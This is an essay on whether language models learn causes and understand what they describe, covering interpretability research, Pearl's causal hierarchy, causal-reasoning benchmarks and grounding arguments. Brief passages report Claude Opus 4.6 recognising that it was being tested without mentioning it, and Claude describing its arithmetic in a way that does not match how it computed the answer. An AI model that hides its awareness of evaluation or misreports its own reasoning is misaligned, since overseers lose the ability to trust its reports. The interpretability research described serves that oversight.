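Unlike an Othello board, the world that a large language model's text describes can't be written down completely, so researchers at Anthropic tried to trace how a model reaches particular answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method called circuit tracing. The method breaks the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as "Texas", and draws a graph of how they influence one another and the output for a single prompt. The graph is only a partial account, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing features inside the model.

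In the earlier example about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained both the two steps through Texas and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, which looks like a memorised association. Both contributed to the answer. The model therefore relied partly on surface cues and partly on a general procedure, which the mechanism claim usually presents as alternatives.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes edits similar to those in Othello-GPT. Given the prompt "the opposite of small is", the model normally continues with "large". When the researchers replaced its internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", it continued with "little". Lindsey and colleagues also found that when Claude writes a rhyming poem, it represents possible rhymes internally before it starts a line. So a model that generates one token at a time can still prepare for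 words that come much later.

These findings are about selected prompts. When the research came out, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that its developers did not understand how models do most of the things they do. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining neural networks. A complete account of their mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. Lindsey attributes the change to the needs of current safety work. For example, newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor what happens inside them. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

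Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In an image model with an improved architecture, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He presents the wider claim, which covers models with trillions of parameters, as a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to would not by itself explain how the neurons produce an answer together.

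A newer approach translates a model's internal states into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the description to be true. The descriptions still became more informative during training, and they helped reveal cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it. The researchers checked such findings with other methods. This is necessary because a description is information decoded from the state, which can suggest what the model has represented, but editing the state or some other test is needed to establish whether the model used it.

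## Can a model trained on observations learn about causes?

Researchers edit a network's internal states because reading a state does not show what effect it has. A model that learns from existing data is limited in a similar way, because it can learn which things occur together but cannot, during training, change one of them and see what happens to the others. Pearl's objection to deep learning starts from this limit and is the best argument for the causal claim, that a model cannot predict what an intervention would do.

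### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels by the causal knowledge they require. Association, or seeing, concerns what an observation indicates, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Intervention, or doing, concerns what an action would change, such as whether an aspirin would cure a headache. Counterfactuals, or imagining, concern what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. Pearl argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that each level needs information the levels below cannot supply. Even an experiment cannot settle a counterfactual, because nobody can withhold a drug from a patient who already took it.

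*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which patients who take a drug survive more often than those who don't, even though giving it to everyone would lower the survival rate. A quarter of the patients with a disease have a natural resistance to it. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

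In this population, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only the resistant 25% would survive, and if nobody took it,

$$0.25\times0.7+0.75\times0.3=0.40$$

of them would. The drug looks very helpful and does harm on average, because the people who take it are mostly those who were likely to survive anyway. The counterfactual question has yet another answer. Of the patients who died without the drug, only 2% would have survived with it.

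### A barometer and a storm

Pearl's barometer example shows why more data would not help. Suppose the barometer reads low on half of all days and high on the other half, and a storm comes on 80% of the low days and 20% of the high days.

In one possible world, low readings cause storms. If someone pushes the needle down, the probability of a storm is $P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{low}))=0.8$, where "do" marks an intervention. In another possible world, air pressure drives both. The barometer always follows the pressure, and storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of high-pressure days. Pushing the needle down leaves the pressure as it was, so

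$$P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{low}))=0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5.$$

The weather records from the two worlds look exactly the same. A model trained on a million days of them could learn the 80% figure very precisely and still be unable to identify which world the records came from.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation, in a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. Let $M$ be a complete description of the causes in some system, and let $L_i(M)$ be the answers to all questions at level $i$. A higher level $j$ "collapses" to level $i$ if every system $M'$ that matches $M$ at level $i$ also matches it at level $j$:

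$$L_i(M')=L_i(M)\;\Rightarrow\;L_j(M')=L_j(M)\quad\text{for all }M'.$$

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states formally that systems in which data from one level of the causal hierarchy (observations, interventions, counterfactuals) determine the answers at a higher level have measure zero. They are as rare as getting exactly 0.5 when picking a random number between 0 and 1. For the step from observations to interventions, there are no exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that observations alone never determine the effects of all interventions.

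However, the theorem applies only to a learner that makes no causal assumptions. Suppose someone looking at the drug data knows that blood pressure is the only thing linking a patient's resistance to the doctor's choice. They can then look at patients with and without high blood pressure separately. Of the patients who take the drug, everyone with high blood pressure survives and 1.64% of the others do. Since 23.75% of all patients have high blood pressure, the survival rate if everyone took the drug would be

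$$0.2375\times1+0.7625\times0.0164=0.25.$$

This is the right answer, and it comes from observations plus one piece of causal knowledge. A model could not have learned that knowledge from the survival figures, but it could have learned it from a sentence about how doctors prescribe the drug.

### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) call this a loophole in the theorem. Text contains many statements about causes, so a language model can learn causal facts as correlations between words. Zečević and colleagues argue that such a model recites causal knowledge without understanding causes.

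One of their examples is the correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has, which is probably due to wealth. In a simplified version, each country flips three fair coins, one each for wealth, chocolate and Nobel prizes. It eats a lot of chocolate if the wealth and chocolate coins both come up heads, and it has many laureates if the wealth and Nobel coins both come up heads. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the share with many laureates at a quarter.

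Nobody can tell from figures on chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes alone whether chocolate causes the prizes, but an article might state that it doesn't and that wealth causes both. Zečević and colleagues describe the source of such statements as a second causal model. They call it "meta" because observing it answers questions about interventions in the first model, the one relating wealth, chocolate and prizes. They conjecture that whenever a language model gives a correct causal answer, the fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training loss. They admit that two of the three things needed to prove this are close to impossible to check. Their experiments test only the third, whether models give the right causal answers.

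The results were mixed. One set of 20 questions was about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, and two other models got 50% and 20%, although always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got them all right, but an earlier version of the paper was online before it was trained. The researchers also asked about every pair of variables in six systems with an accepted causal structure. GPT-3's answers could change considerably with the wording of the question. Looking up the most similar statement in a database of causal facts worked about as well as asking GPT-3.

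This is good evidence that recall could account for what GPT-3 knew about causes, but it doesn't establish the conjecture, and one result counts against it. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains of invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and it had no facts about these to recite. It could have learned from text that a cause of a cause is usually a cause, but applying that rule to new cases is more than reciting.

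Calling the models "parrots" also holds them to a standard that people often fail to meet. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer read or heard it and never examined the data. Zečević and colleagues themselves compare the models to people who simply remember that it gets colder at higher altitudes.

### Working out causes from correlations

A model that can only recite should fail when it has to infer causes. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of this called Corr2Cause. Each question lists all the correlations among two to six variables with names like A and B, and the model decides whether a causal statement follows. The questions stipulate that there are no hidden variables, which makes some causal conclusions possible.

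Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. Then A and B must both cause C, just as a flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car from starting. Now suppose that A and B do correlate, but become independent once we know C. Then C might cause both, or it might be the middle of a chain from A to B or from B to A. We can't conclude that A causes C, because that is false in two of these three cases.

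About 85% of the statements in the test do not follow, so a model could get 85% right by always answering "no". Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right and $R$ is the share of valid statements to which it answers "yes". A model that always answers "no" gets zero.

None of the 17 models originally tested did well. When Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) reran the test in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, later reasoning models did much better.

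| Model | Tested by | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| Random guessing | Jin and colleagues | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | Jin and colleagues | 29.1 |
| BART MNLI, the best of the 17 | Jin and colleagues | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | 64.6 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | 79.8 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | 83.8 |

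Jin and colleagues also trained models on Corr2Cause questions. The best model scored 94.7%, but its score fell to 55.5% when the researchers reworded the causal statements and to 67.9% when they changed the letters that named the variables. The model had evidently learned a lot about how the questions were written.

The reasoning models received no such training, but Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar told them to use a standard procedure called the PC algorithm. It removes the links between independent variables, identifies common effects, and then works out the direction of as many other links as it can. With four prompts, the model carried out one stage at a time. The scores therefore show that a language model can follow a procedure for inferring causes, but not that it would have chosen the procedure without help. The questions had also been public for about two years, so the models may have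 seen them in training. Still, knowing facts about causes would not have helped, because the variables had names like A and B.

### When seeing and doing give the same answer

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of high scores on another popular test, CLadder. Each question describes a small causal system, gives some probabilities, and requires a yes or no answer at one of Pearl's three levels. Current reasoning models regularly get more than 90% right, but Clarke and colleagues got 87% with a random forest, a simple type of classifier, using only superficial features of the text.

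A model can take a shortcut on many CLadder questions about interventions by comparing two of the probabilities. In the barometer example, it would compare 80% with 20% and conclude that pushing the needle down brings storms. That conclusion is wrong if air pressure drives both the needle and the storms, but in CLadder the shortcut nearly always gives the right answer. A test can show whether a model distinguishes doing from seeing only if the two often lead to different answers.

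When Clarke and colleagues then removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A model might guess the missing causes from the story, as a person could, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The models also still scored 11 to 21 points above chance when the probabilities needed for the answer were missing, which is harder to explain.

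The same kind of model did about as well as guessing on CounterBench, a similar test with abstract variable names, scoring between 48.6% and 52.2%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the questions on the web. But their random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so CounterBench must also contain shortcuts, which the leading models were not using.

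Models had improved on simpler counterfactuals by 2024. González and Nori (2024) found in *Does Reasoning Emerge?* that GPT-3.5 could tell almost perfectly whether a number was divisible by 6. When GPT-3.5 had to suppose that the number was divisible by 3, whether or not it was, it made errors more than 25% of the time. GPT-4 made few errors on either kind of question.

The best evidence about current models comes from Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*. They generated new causal systems, wrote a story for each one, and gave the models data and tools to analyse it. In one story, farmers get a subsidy for irrigation, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The soil's permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. For some questions, the right response is that the data cannot provide an answer.

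On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, GPT-6 Astra got 96% right in an exam modelled on real research and 90% in a harder one, though the first figure covers only about 34 tasks. Every model worked out the causal structure from the stories almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was to conclude that an effect could be worked out from the data when it could not, usually because the system contained an instrument, a variable like the subsidy that influences the outcome only through the cause of interest. Textbooks present instruments as a way to deal with hidden causes, but an instrument gives the average effect only under further assumptions. The models may have recognised the textbook situation without checking whether the method applied.

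These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the causal claim, because the systems were new and many of the tasks required the model to distinguish intervening from observing. But the stories described what caused what, so the models were applying causal assumptions and did not have to discover them from the data.

### Learning to experiment by watching

The theorem describes the situation of a weather model trained only on barometer readings and storms, but not that of a language model, whose training data include reports of experiments. A medical paper may describe how researchers gave a drug to a random half of their patients and counted the deaths in each group. The model receives these numbers as text, but they measure the effect of an intervention. Programmers' posts about changing one line and rerunning the program contain the same kind of information. A model that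 learns from such text will also pick up false claims about causes, as Zečević and colleagues point out.

Written reports of experiments also show how to run them. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to experiment without doing any experiments in training. They trained agents to imitate an expert that first intervened on some variables to find out what caused what, then used the result to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves, they experimented on new systems and used causal links that never appeared in their training data. Language models trained only to predict text could do something similar when the prompt included a few examples with explanations.

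This doesn't contradict the theorem. The agent's training cannot tell it whether barometers cause storms, but it can teach the agent to push the needle down and see. If storms follow 16 of 20 pushes, then

$$\frac{0.8^{16}\times0.2^{4}}{0.5^{20}}\approx47,$$

so this result is 47 times as likely if low readings cause storms as it is if air pressure drives both. What the agent learned by watching is a strategy, and it gets the causal facts later by acting. The strategy is useless if the agent can't intervene, and Lampinen's agents did it in much simpler settings than most scientists face.

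### Does a capable agent need a causal model?

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. If its decisions are perfect, the model must be exact.

The idea of the proof is to use the agent's decisions as a measuring instrument. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting a storm or a calm day. We tell it that someone will push the needle down, and that with probability $q$ something will also prevent any storm. If $p$ stands for $P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{low}))$, the probability of a storm is $(1-q)p$. A perfect agent predicts calm once this falls below a half. In the world where low readings cause storms, it switches when

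$$(1-q)\times0.8=0.5,\qquad q=0.375.$$

In the world where air pressure drives both, the agent switches as soon as $q$ is above zero. An observer can therefore work out $p$ from the switching point, without looking inside the agent. Other shifts reveal other parts of its causal model.

The theorem assumes that the shifts include changes to every variable that affects the agent's reward, and that the agent knows what has changed. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter those variables, just as a forecast doesn't change the weather. Finally, the best decision must depend on the shift, because otherwise the agent could always make the same decision without learning anything about causes.

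In 2025, Richens, Everitt and two co-authors proved a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. If an agent can reliably achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps, one can work out a model of its actions' effects from its behaviour. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 80% of the time. The agent must press it 100 times and can choose between two goals, opening the door at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. A good agent will choose the second goal when $r$ is well below 80 and the first when $r$ is well above it, so one can estimate the 80% from the value of $r$ at which its choice switches. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its model must be, though an agent that only pursues goals one step ahead may not need a model.

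This proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, that the environment has finitely many states and rules that never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It shows that such an agent must contain a model of the effects of its own actions, but not necessarily of the effects of every change someone else might make.

Present models don't clearly meet the conditions of either theorem. The robots that moved downward at the word "red" failed under a very small shift, and the transformer that predicted orbits well could not use what it had learned about them to predict forces. In *CausalGame* (2026), a test of causal thinking in games, GPT-5.5's average survival rate was 67.8%, but only 32.6% in a version with a shift in the environment. Language models also work in environments they can only partly observe.

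Under the assumptions of their theorems, Richens and Everitt rule out an agent that copes with every shift but knows only correlations. Developers who build very robust agents will therefore have built agents with causal knowledge, whether or not they intended to. The theorems don't prove that any existing model has learned about causes, but a model that fails under some shifts may still know some causes.

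### Models that act

Many current models also learn by acting. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning on the level of doing, because an agent that chooses an action and receives the result has intervened. During post-training, a coding model may change a line of a program, run the tests and receive a reward if they pass. This gives it evidence that the change made the tests pass, which it could not get from a collection of finished programs.

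This kind of feedback teaches a model only about things it can change. A model rewarded for correct answers in mathematics learns which steps lead to a reward, but it gets no new evidence about whether aspirin relieves headaches. Most robots don't get this feedback at all, because they learn by imitating recordings of someone else's actions and don't test their own.

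## Do these models understand what they describe?

A critic can accept that a model that runs experiments can find out what causes storms, and still deny that the word "storm" in its output refers to storms. This denial is the meaning claim. The philosophical arguments for it are older than language models, and the best known is about a man who answers questions in a language he can't read.

### The Chinese room

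In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burned one and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story, but Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that it did not.

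John Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back. Without his knowing it, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he doesn't have in the room, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

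A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But Searle's answer assumes that a person understands whatever any system inside him understands, which his opponents deny.

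Intuitions about a man with a rulebook may also not hold for a computation as large as a language model's. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token, and a person doing one a second would take about 500 years. This difference in scale makes the intuitions harder to trust, but it doesn't refute the argument.

The argument covers every possible program, so no experiment on a model could count against it. The psychologist Stevan Harnad recast it as a problem that might be solvable. In 1990 he compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols. The symbol grounding problem is how to make the meanings of a system's symbols intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as *An Essay concerning machine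 understanding* (2024) quotes him.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's proposal to ground a basic set of symbols in sensory representations. The system could then build up the rest by combining those symbols. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description what a zebra is.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate:

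$$M\subseteq E\times I.$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents. To understand an expression $e$ is to work out the intent $i$ behind it. A model trained only on text receives many examples of $e$ and none of $i$, so they argue that it cannot learn the relation between expressions and intents.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies from statistical patterns. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can't build one, because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but its reply, "Cool idea, great job!", is plausible enough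 to pass. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't give her a useful answer. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same emergency.

The bear example is a poor test of the theory because the outcome depends on what text the octopus has seen. The octopus had intercepted only everyday conversation, whereas current models have learned from survival manuals and readily give advice about bears. By the definition above, a critic can correctly reply that even good advice might be form without meaning, but then the octopus's failure to give good advice wasn't evidence of missing meaning either.

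In their second example, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. They define a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs, which this model never receives. A coding agent that runs programs during post-training does receive examples of that function, so by their definition it has evidence about what programs mean. Their argument concerns systems trained only to predict strings, and most current products are no longer trained that way.

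### Do cameras and sensors help?

According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle held that the whole system would still not understand Chinese even with cameras and microphones added. On Harnad's view, the system might lack understanding precisely because it has no such sensors.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People connect words to the world through perception and action, through reliable channels of information, and through social practices in which others can ask them to justify what they say. The texts people write contain the results of these connections, and a model uses those results without having any such connection itself. In the paper's mathematical framework, people have an "experience" relation from their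 own situation to the world, and the model's route from question to answer does not include it.

Floridi and colleagues think adding images doesn't change this. A photograph is a representation that people made with a device, so a model that links the word "Paris" to pictures of Paris has correlated two representations. They say the same about tool output and robots' sensor data. They also discuss an experiment by Wu and colleagues. In it, a matching scene helped a model predict a word more than co-occurrence alone would explain, and disabling the parts of the network that carried the information made prediction worse. Floridi and colleagues regard this as a more sophisticated way around the problem.

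The argument works best for captioned photographs, which people choose, frame and describe. It works less well for a watch's accelerometer readings, which change because the wrist moves, without anyone interpreting them first. This causal link looks like the reliable channel of information that Floridi and colleagues list as one kind of grounding. The human brain doesn't receive the world directly either, since the eye converts light into nerve signals. Floridi and colleagues answer that human perception is richer, continuous and tied to a body and a community. Those differences are real, but most are matters of degree. If the decisive difference is conscious experience, better cameras won't settle the dispute.

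*Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) makes the milder claim that current multimodal models achieve only shallow grounding. Children learn words like "dog" while handling and looking at things, and build words like "democracy" on top of them. A typical robot model starts from a language model that has already learned both kinds of word from text. It then receives many images but acts very little. Researchers can test this objection by changing the order of training. It has some support from Brown and colleagues' finding that models do worse on visual questions when images come late in training, although those models never acted.

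Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could work out that the person would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent and the popcorn was visible. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt stated what the person could see. The models had apparently failed to infer that a person can see into a transparent bag, but could reason about the person's beliefs once told this.

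### Could a model's words have meaning without a body?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, a view called conceptual role semantics, rather than from reference to objects. For example, part of the meaning of "dog" is that every dog is an animal. A model trained on text could learn many such relations, and so have some of the meaning of "dog" without having encountered a dog.

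On this view, experiments can provide evidence for or against a model's understanding. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but couldn't continue a poem in it, so its concept of the scheme lacked part of the normal role. The reversal curse is a similar gap, since a model that can produce a name from a description but not the description from the name has learned the relation in only one direction.

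Floridi and colleagues object that human concepts get their roles partly from experience and social practice, so a copy of the relations isn't the same thing. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) add that conceptual role semantics presupposes non-linguistic representations, which they think the models clearly lack. They do accept that models can develop internal states that track the world.

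Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves how the squares and discs relate to one another. But the same lists could describe coloured lights in the windows of a building, switched on and off by the same rules, so these relations, or conceptual roles, don't determine whether the network represents discs or lights. Someone who thinks meaning consists of relations can say that the difference doesn't matter, but someone who thinks meaning requires reference needs something outside the lists to settle which of the two the network represents.

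In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors inside a neural network could refer to things, and they look for the answer in the model's history. Harnad's earlier version of the problem was about symbolic programs, not neural networks. As Floridi and colleagues summarise the argument, training on human feedback might give internal states the function of tracking the world, and predicting text might do so in limited domains. Suppose an internal state varies with whether a city is a national capital, and training preserved that state because it led to answers that people judged correct. The state then has the function of tracking capitals, so being active for Sydney would be an error, which it wouldn't be if the state merely happened to vary with capitals.

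Floridi and colleagues reply that such a connection is second-hand, because it runs through what people wrote or approved. But people's words often refer second-hand too. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes the theory that people who never met Napoleon can refer to him because each speaker learned the name from others, in a chain that leads back to him. A model trained on those speakers' texts may be at the end of the same chain. The critic's best answer is that a person who borrows the name "Napoleon" has other words, like "hat" and "horse", that are connected to direct experience, while a text-only model has borrowed all its words. It is an open question whether words can refer to things when all of them are borrowed, though this is less of a problem for a model that also receives images.

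### Four accounts of understanding

Understanding may require more than meaningful words, and researchers disagree about what. "There's definitely no consensus," Keyon Vafa said in Harvard's *Does AI understand?*

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and is right on 83% of a test. The other uses the formula

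$$d=\tfrac12 g t^2,$$

which ignores air resistance, and is right on 76%. The table wins the test. But if it has no entry for 2.5 seconds, it can't answer at all, while the formula gives 30.6 metres on Earth and, with a different value of $g$, 5.1 metres on the Moon. Two scientists could agree on all of this and still disagree about which program understands falling objects better, if one thinks that performance is what understanding consists of and the other treats it as evidence about something inside.

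*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) mentions four accounts of understanding that philosophers have defended. The first is that understanding something means grasping its causes, and so knowing how a change in one thing would affect another. By this standard, the best current models understand quite a lot. GPT-6 Astra usually answered questions about newly invented causal systems correctly when a story described their structure, although models often failed to notice when the data couldn't settle a question. The transformer that predicted orbits but couldn't work out forces understood much less.

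If understanding is instead the ability to apply knowledge to new cases, the answer differs between models, since one model can prove a new theorem while another can fail to depict a book being used to hammer in a nail. The answer also depends on what is being tested. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the same model with tools, and from the model and its user working as a unit.

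Models do worst by the third account, on which understanding a subject requires beliefs about it that fit together. Besides the rhyme scheme, Queloz and Beckmann cite how Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the sum is around 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it did this, Claude describes carrying the one, as taught in school. The answer is correct and the explanation describes a valid method, but that method has little to do with how the network got the answer.

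The fourth account identifies understanding with compression, or replacing many separate facts with one rule. There is good evidence that models do this, at least in arithmetic. Researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B turns months into ordinary numbers and processes them with the same 28 neurons that it uses for weekdays, hours and plain sums. They had expected it to add months on an internal circle with 12 positions. To find the month eight months after June, it computes $6+8=14$ and then converts 14 to February. The shared neurons suggest a general rule, because a table of memorised answers would not need to share anything between months and weekdays.

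Some philosophers think understanding also requires a certain history or experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that her daughter hasn't felt it. If understanding love requires having felt it, the quality of a model's essays on love is irrelevant to whether it understands love. Chen and colleagues don't choose between these accounts of understanding. The choice may reasonably depend on the purpose, since a person may want more understanding from a therapist than from a chess program.

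### The practical case for assuming correlation

Doctors and other users can't wait for philosophers to agree, and there is a good argument that they should treat a model as correlational in the meantime.

Until recently, only people could hold a varied conversation, so it made sense to treat fluent language as a sign of a mind. Freire and colleagues call the habit of doing this with language models "linguistic pareidolia", comparing it to seeing faces in clouds. People may keep doing it even when they know they are talking to a machine. Freire and colleagues also cite critics who think that crediting models with even a limited kind of human-like knowledge is "misguided and downright dangerous", because it leads people to misjudge the technology's limits.

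Exam scores can lead to the same mistake. A high score on the American bar exam is good evidence that a person is fit to practise law, because people who can answer the questions usually have other abilities that lawyers need. GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but Chen and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind the exam may not hold for AI. Someone who says the model "understands the law" is likely to make those assumptions without noticing.

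Assuming that a model relies on correlation also suggests how to check its output. A patient who thinks that it produces whatever usually follows a request like hers has reason to wonder whether her scan made any difference, even if the report is detailed. She can ask the same question without the scan, or with someone else's, and see whether the report changes. This would expose the confident descriptions of absent images, and perhaps the heart attack diagnosis that cited waves missing from the trace. A similar check works for text. If a legal assessment changes when an irrelevant name is changed, or stays the same when a crucial fact is reversed, it shouldn't be trusted. Users can run these tests without access to the network or a theory of meaning.

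Assuming that these models don't understand what they describe can be useful even if the assumption is false. If the patient wrongly assumes that the model doesn't understand her scan, she wastes a few minutes, but if she wrongly assumes that it does, she may get the wrong treatment. People who make this assumption can still use the models. The computer scientist Stratos Idreos points out in Harvard's article that a specialised model could help to find a cure without knowing what disease is. Floridi and colleagues recommend trusting models only in areas where they have demonstrably been reliable, and adding constraints or verification elsewhere.

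### Does the concept of understanding come back in?

Queloz and Beckmann think that people who are cautious in this way still rely on the concept they are trying to avoid. Their example is a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and gets an unexpected diagnosis. She needs to know whether the model matched the right patterns, such as the links between a disease and its symptoms, or superficial ones in the wording. Knowing only that it matches patterns doesn't help her, because that would be true whether the diagnosis was brilliant or absurd. Once she distinguishes the two kinds of pattern and trusts one more than the other, they argue, she is using the concept of understanding under another name.

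She could try to manage with the model's track record. Suppose that 90% of the cases in a benchmark are ordinary and 10% are unusual. One model gets all the ordinary cases right and half the unusual ones, so its score is

$$0.9\times1+0.1\times0.5=0.95.$$

Another model has the same score but gets 95% of both kinds right, so it is much more reliable for the doctor's unusual case than the first model, which is no better than a coin toss. She could look only at cases like hers, but Queloz and Beckmann object that she would need to know what is causing the symptoms to tell which cases are relevantly similar, and the cause is what she wants to find out.

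This objection is weaker than they suggest. The doctor can pick out a group of cases without knowing their causes, such as all those that puzzled her colleagues last year and that later tests resolved. If the model was right about 80% of them, she has a reason to give its suggestion considerable weight. People took aspirin for decades on this sort of evidence before anyone knew how it worked. A track record can therefore be enough for deciding how far to rely on a model in general, whether or not it understands what it describes.

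However, it gives every answer in the group the same 80%, so the doctor can't use it to tell whether this answer is one of the good ones. It also depends on new cases resembling the old ones, an assumption that failed for the pneumonia detector on X-rays from other hospitals.

Removing the input tests the individual answer, but it isn't enough either, because the answer may depend on the wrong part of the input. The pneumonia detector would have passed this test, since it would have done badly without an X-ray, but it relied on the part of the X-ray that revealed the hospital. Queloz and Beckmann describe a version of GPT-2 that reliably judged whether film reviews were positive, but it relied partly on the actors' names, and swapping a name often reversed its judgment. To find this out, a tester has to change the name and leave the opinion alone, and so has to know which of the two should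 matter.

That knowledge is about films or diseases, though, and the tester is the one who needs it. She can conclude that the model's answers depend on the opinion and not the name without adding that the model understands reviews. Queloz and Beckmann would reply that depending on the relevant features and not on others is a large part of what "understanding" means. They are right that "correlational" is too coarse a word for deciding what to trust. But "understanding" also suggests that a model that can explain a task can also perform it, an inference they themselves warn against. A critic can keep the useful distinction and avoid that suggestion by saying that the model depends reliably on the relevant features. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which word is less likely to mislead people.

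### Many mechanisms behind one answer

Queloz and Beckmann want to keep the word "understand" but change what it implies. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel reads the notes on a table and adds its own. The panels correspond to the layers of the network, and the notes to the internal state that each layer passes on. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody is in charge, but the jury must eventually give one verdict. Queloz and Beckmann call this arrangement "polyphonic", echoing the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's account of Dostoevsky's novels, which contain many independent voices and no single governing view.

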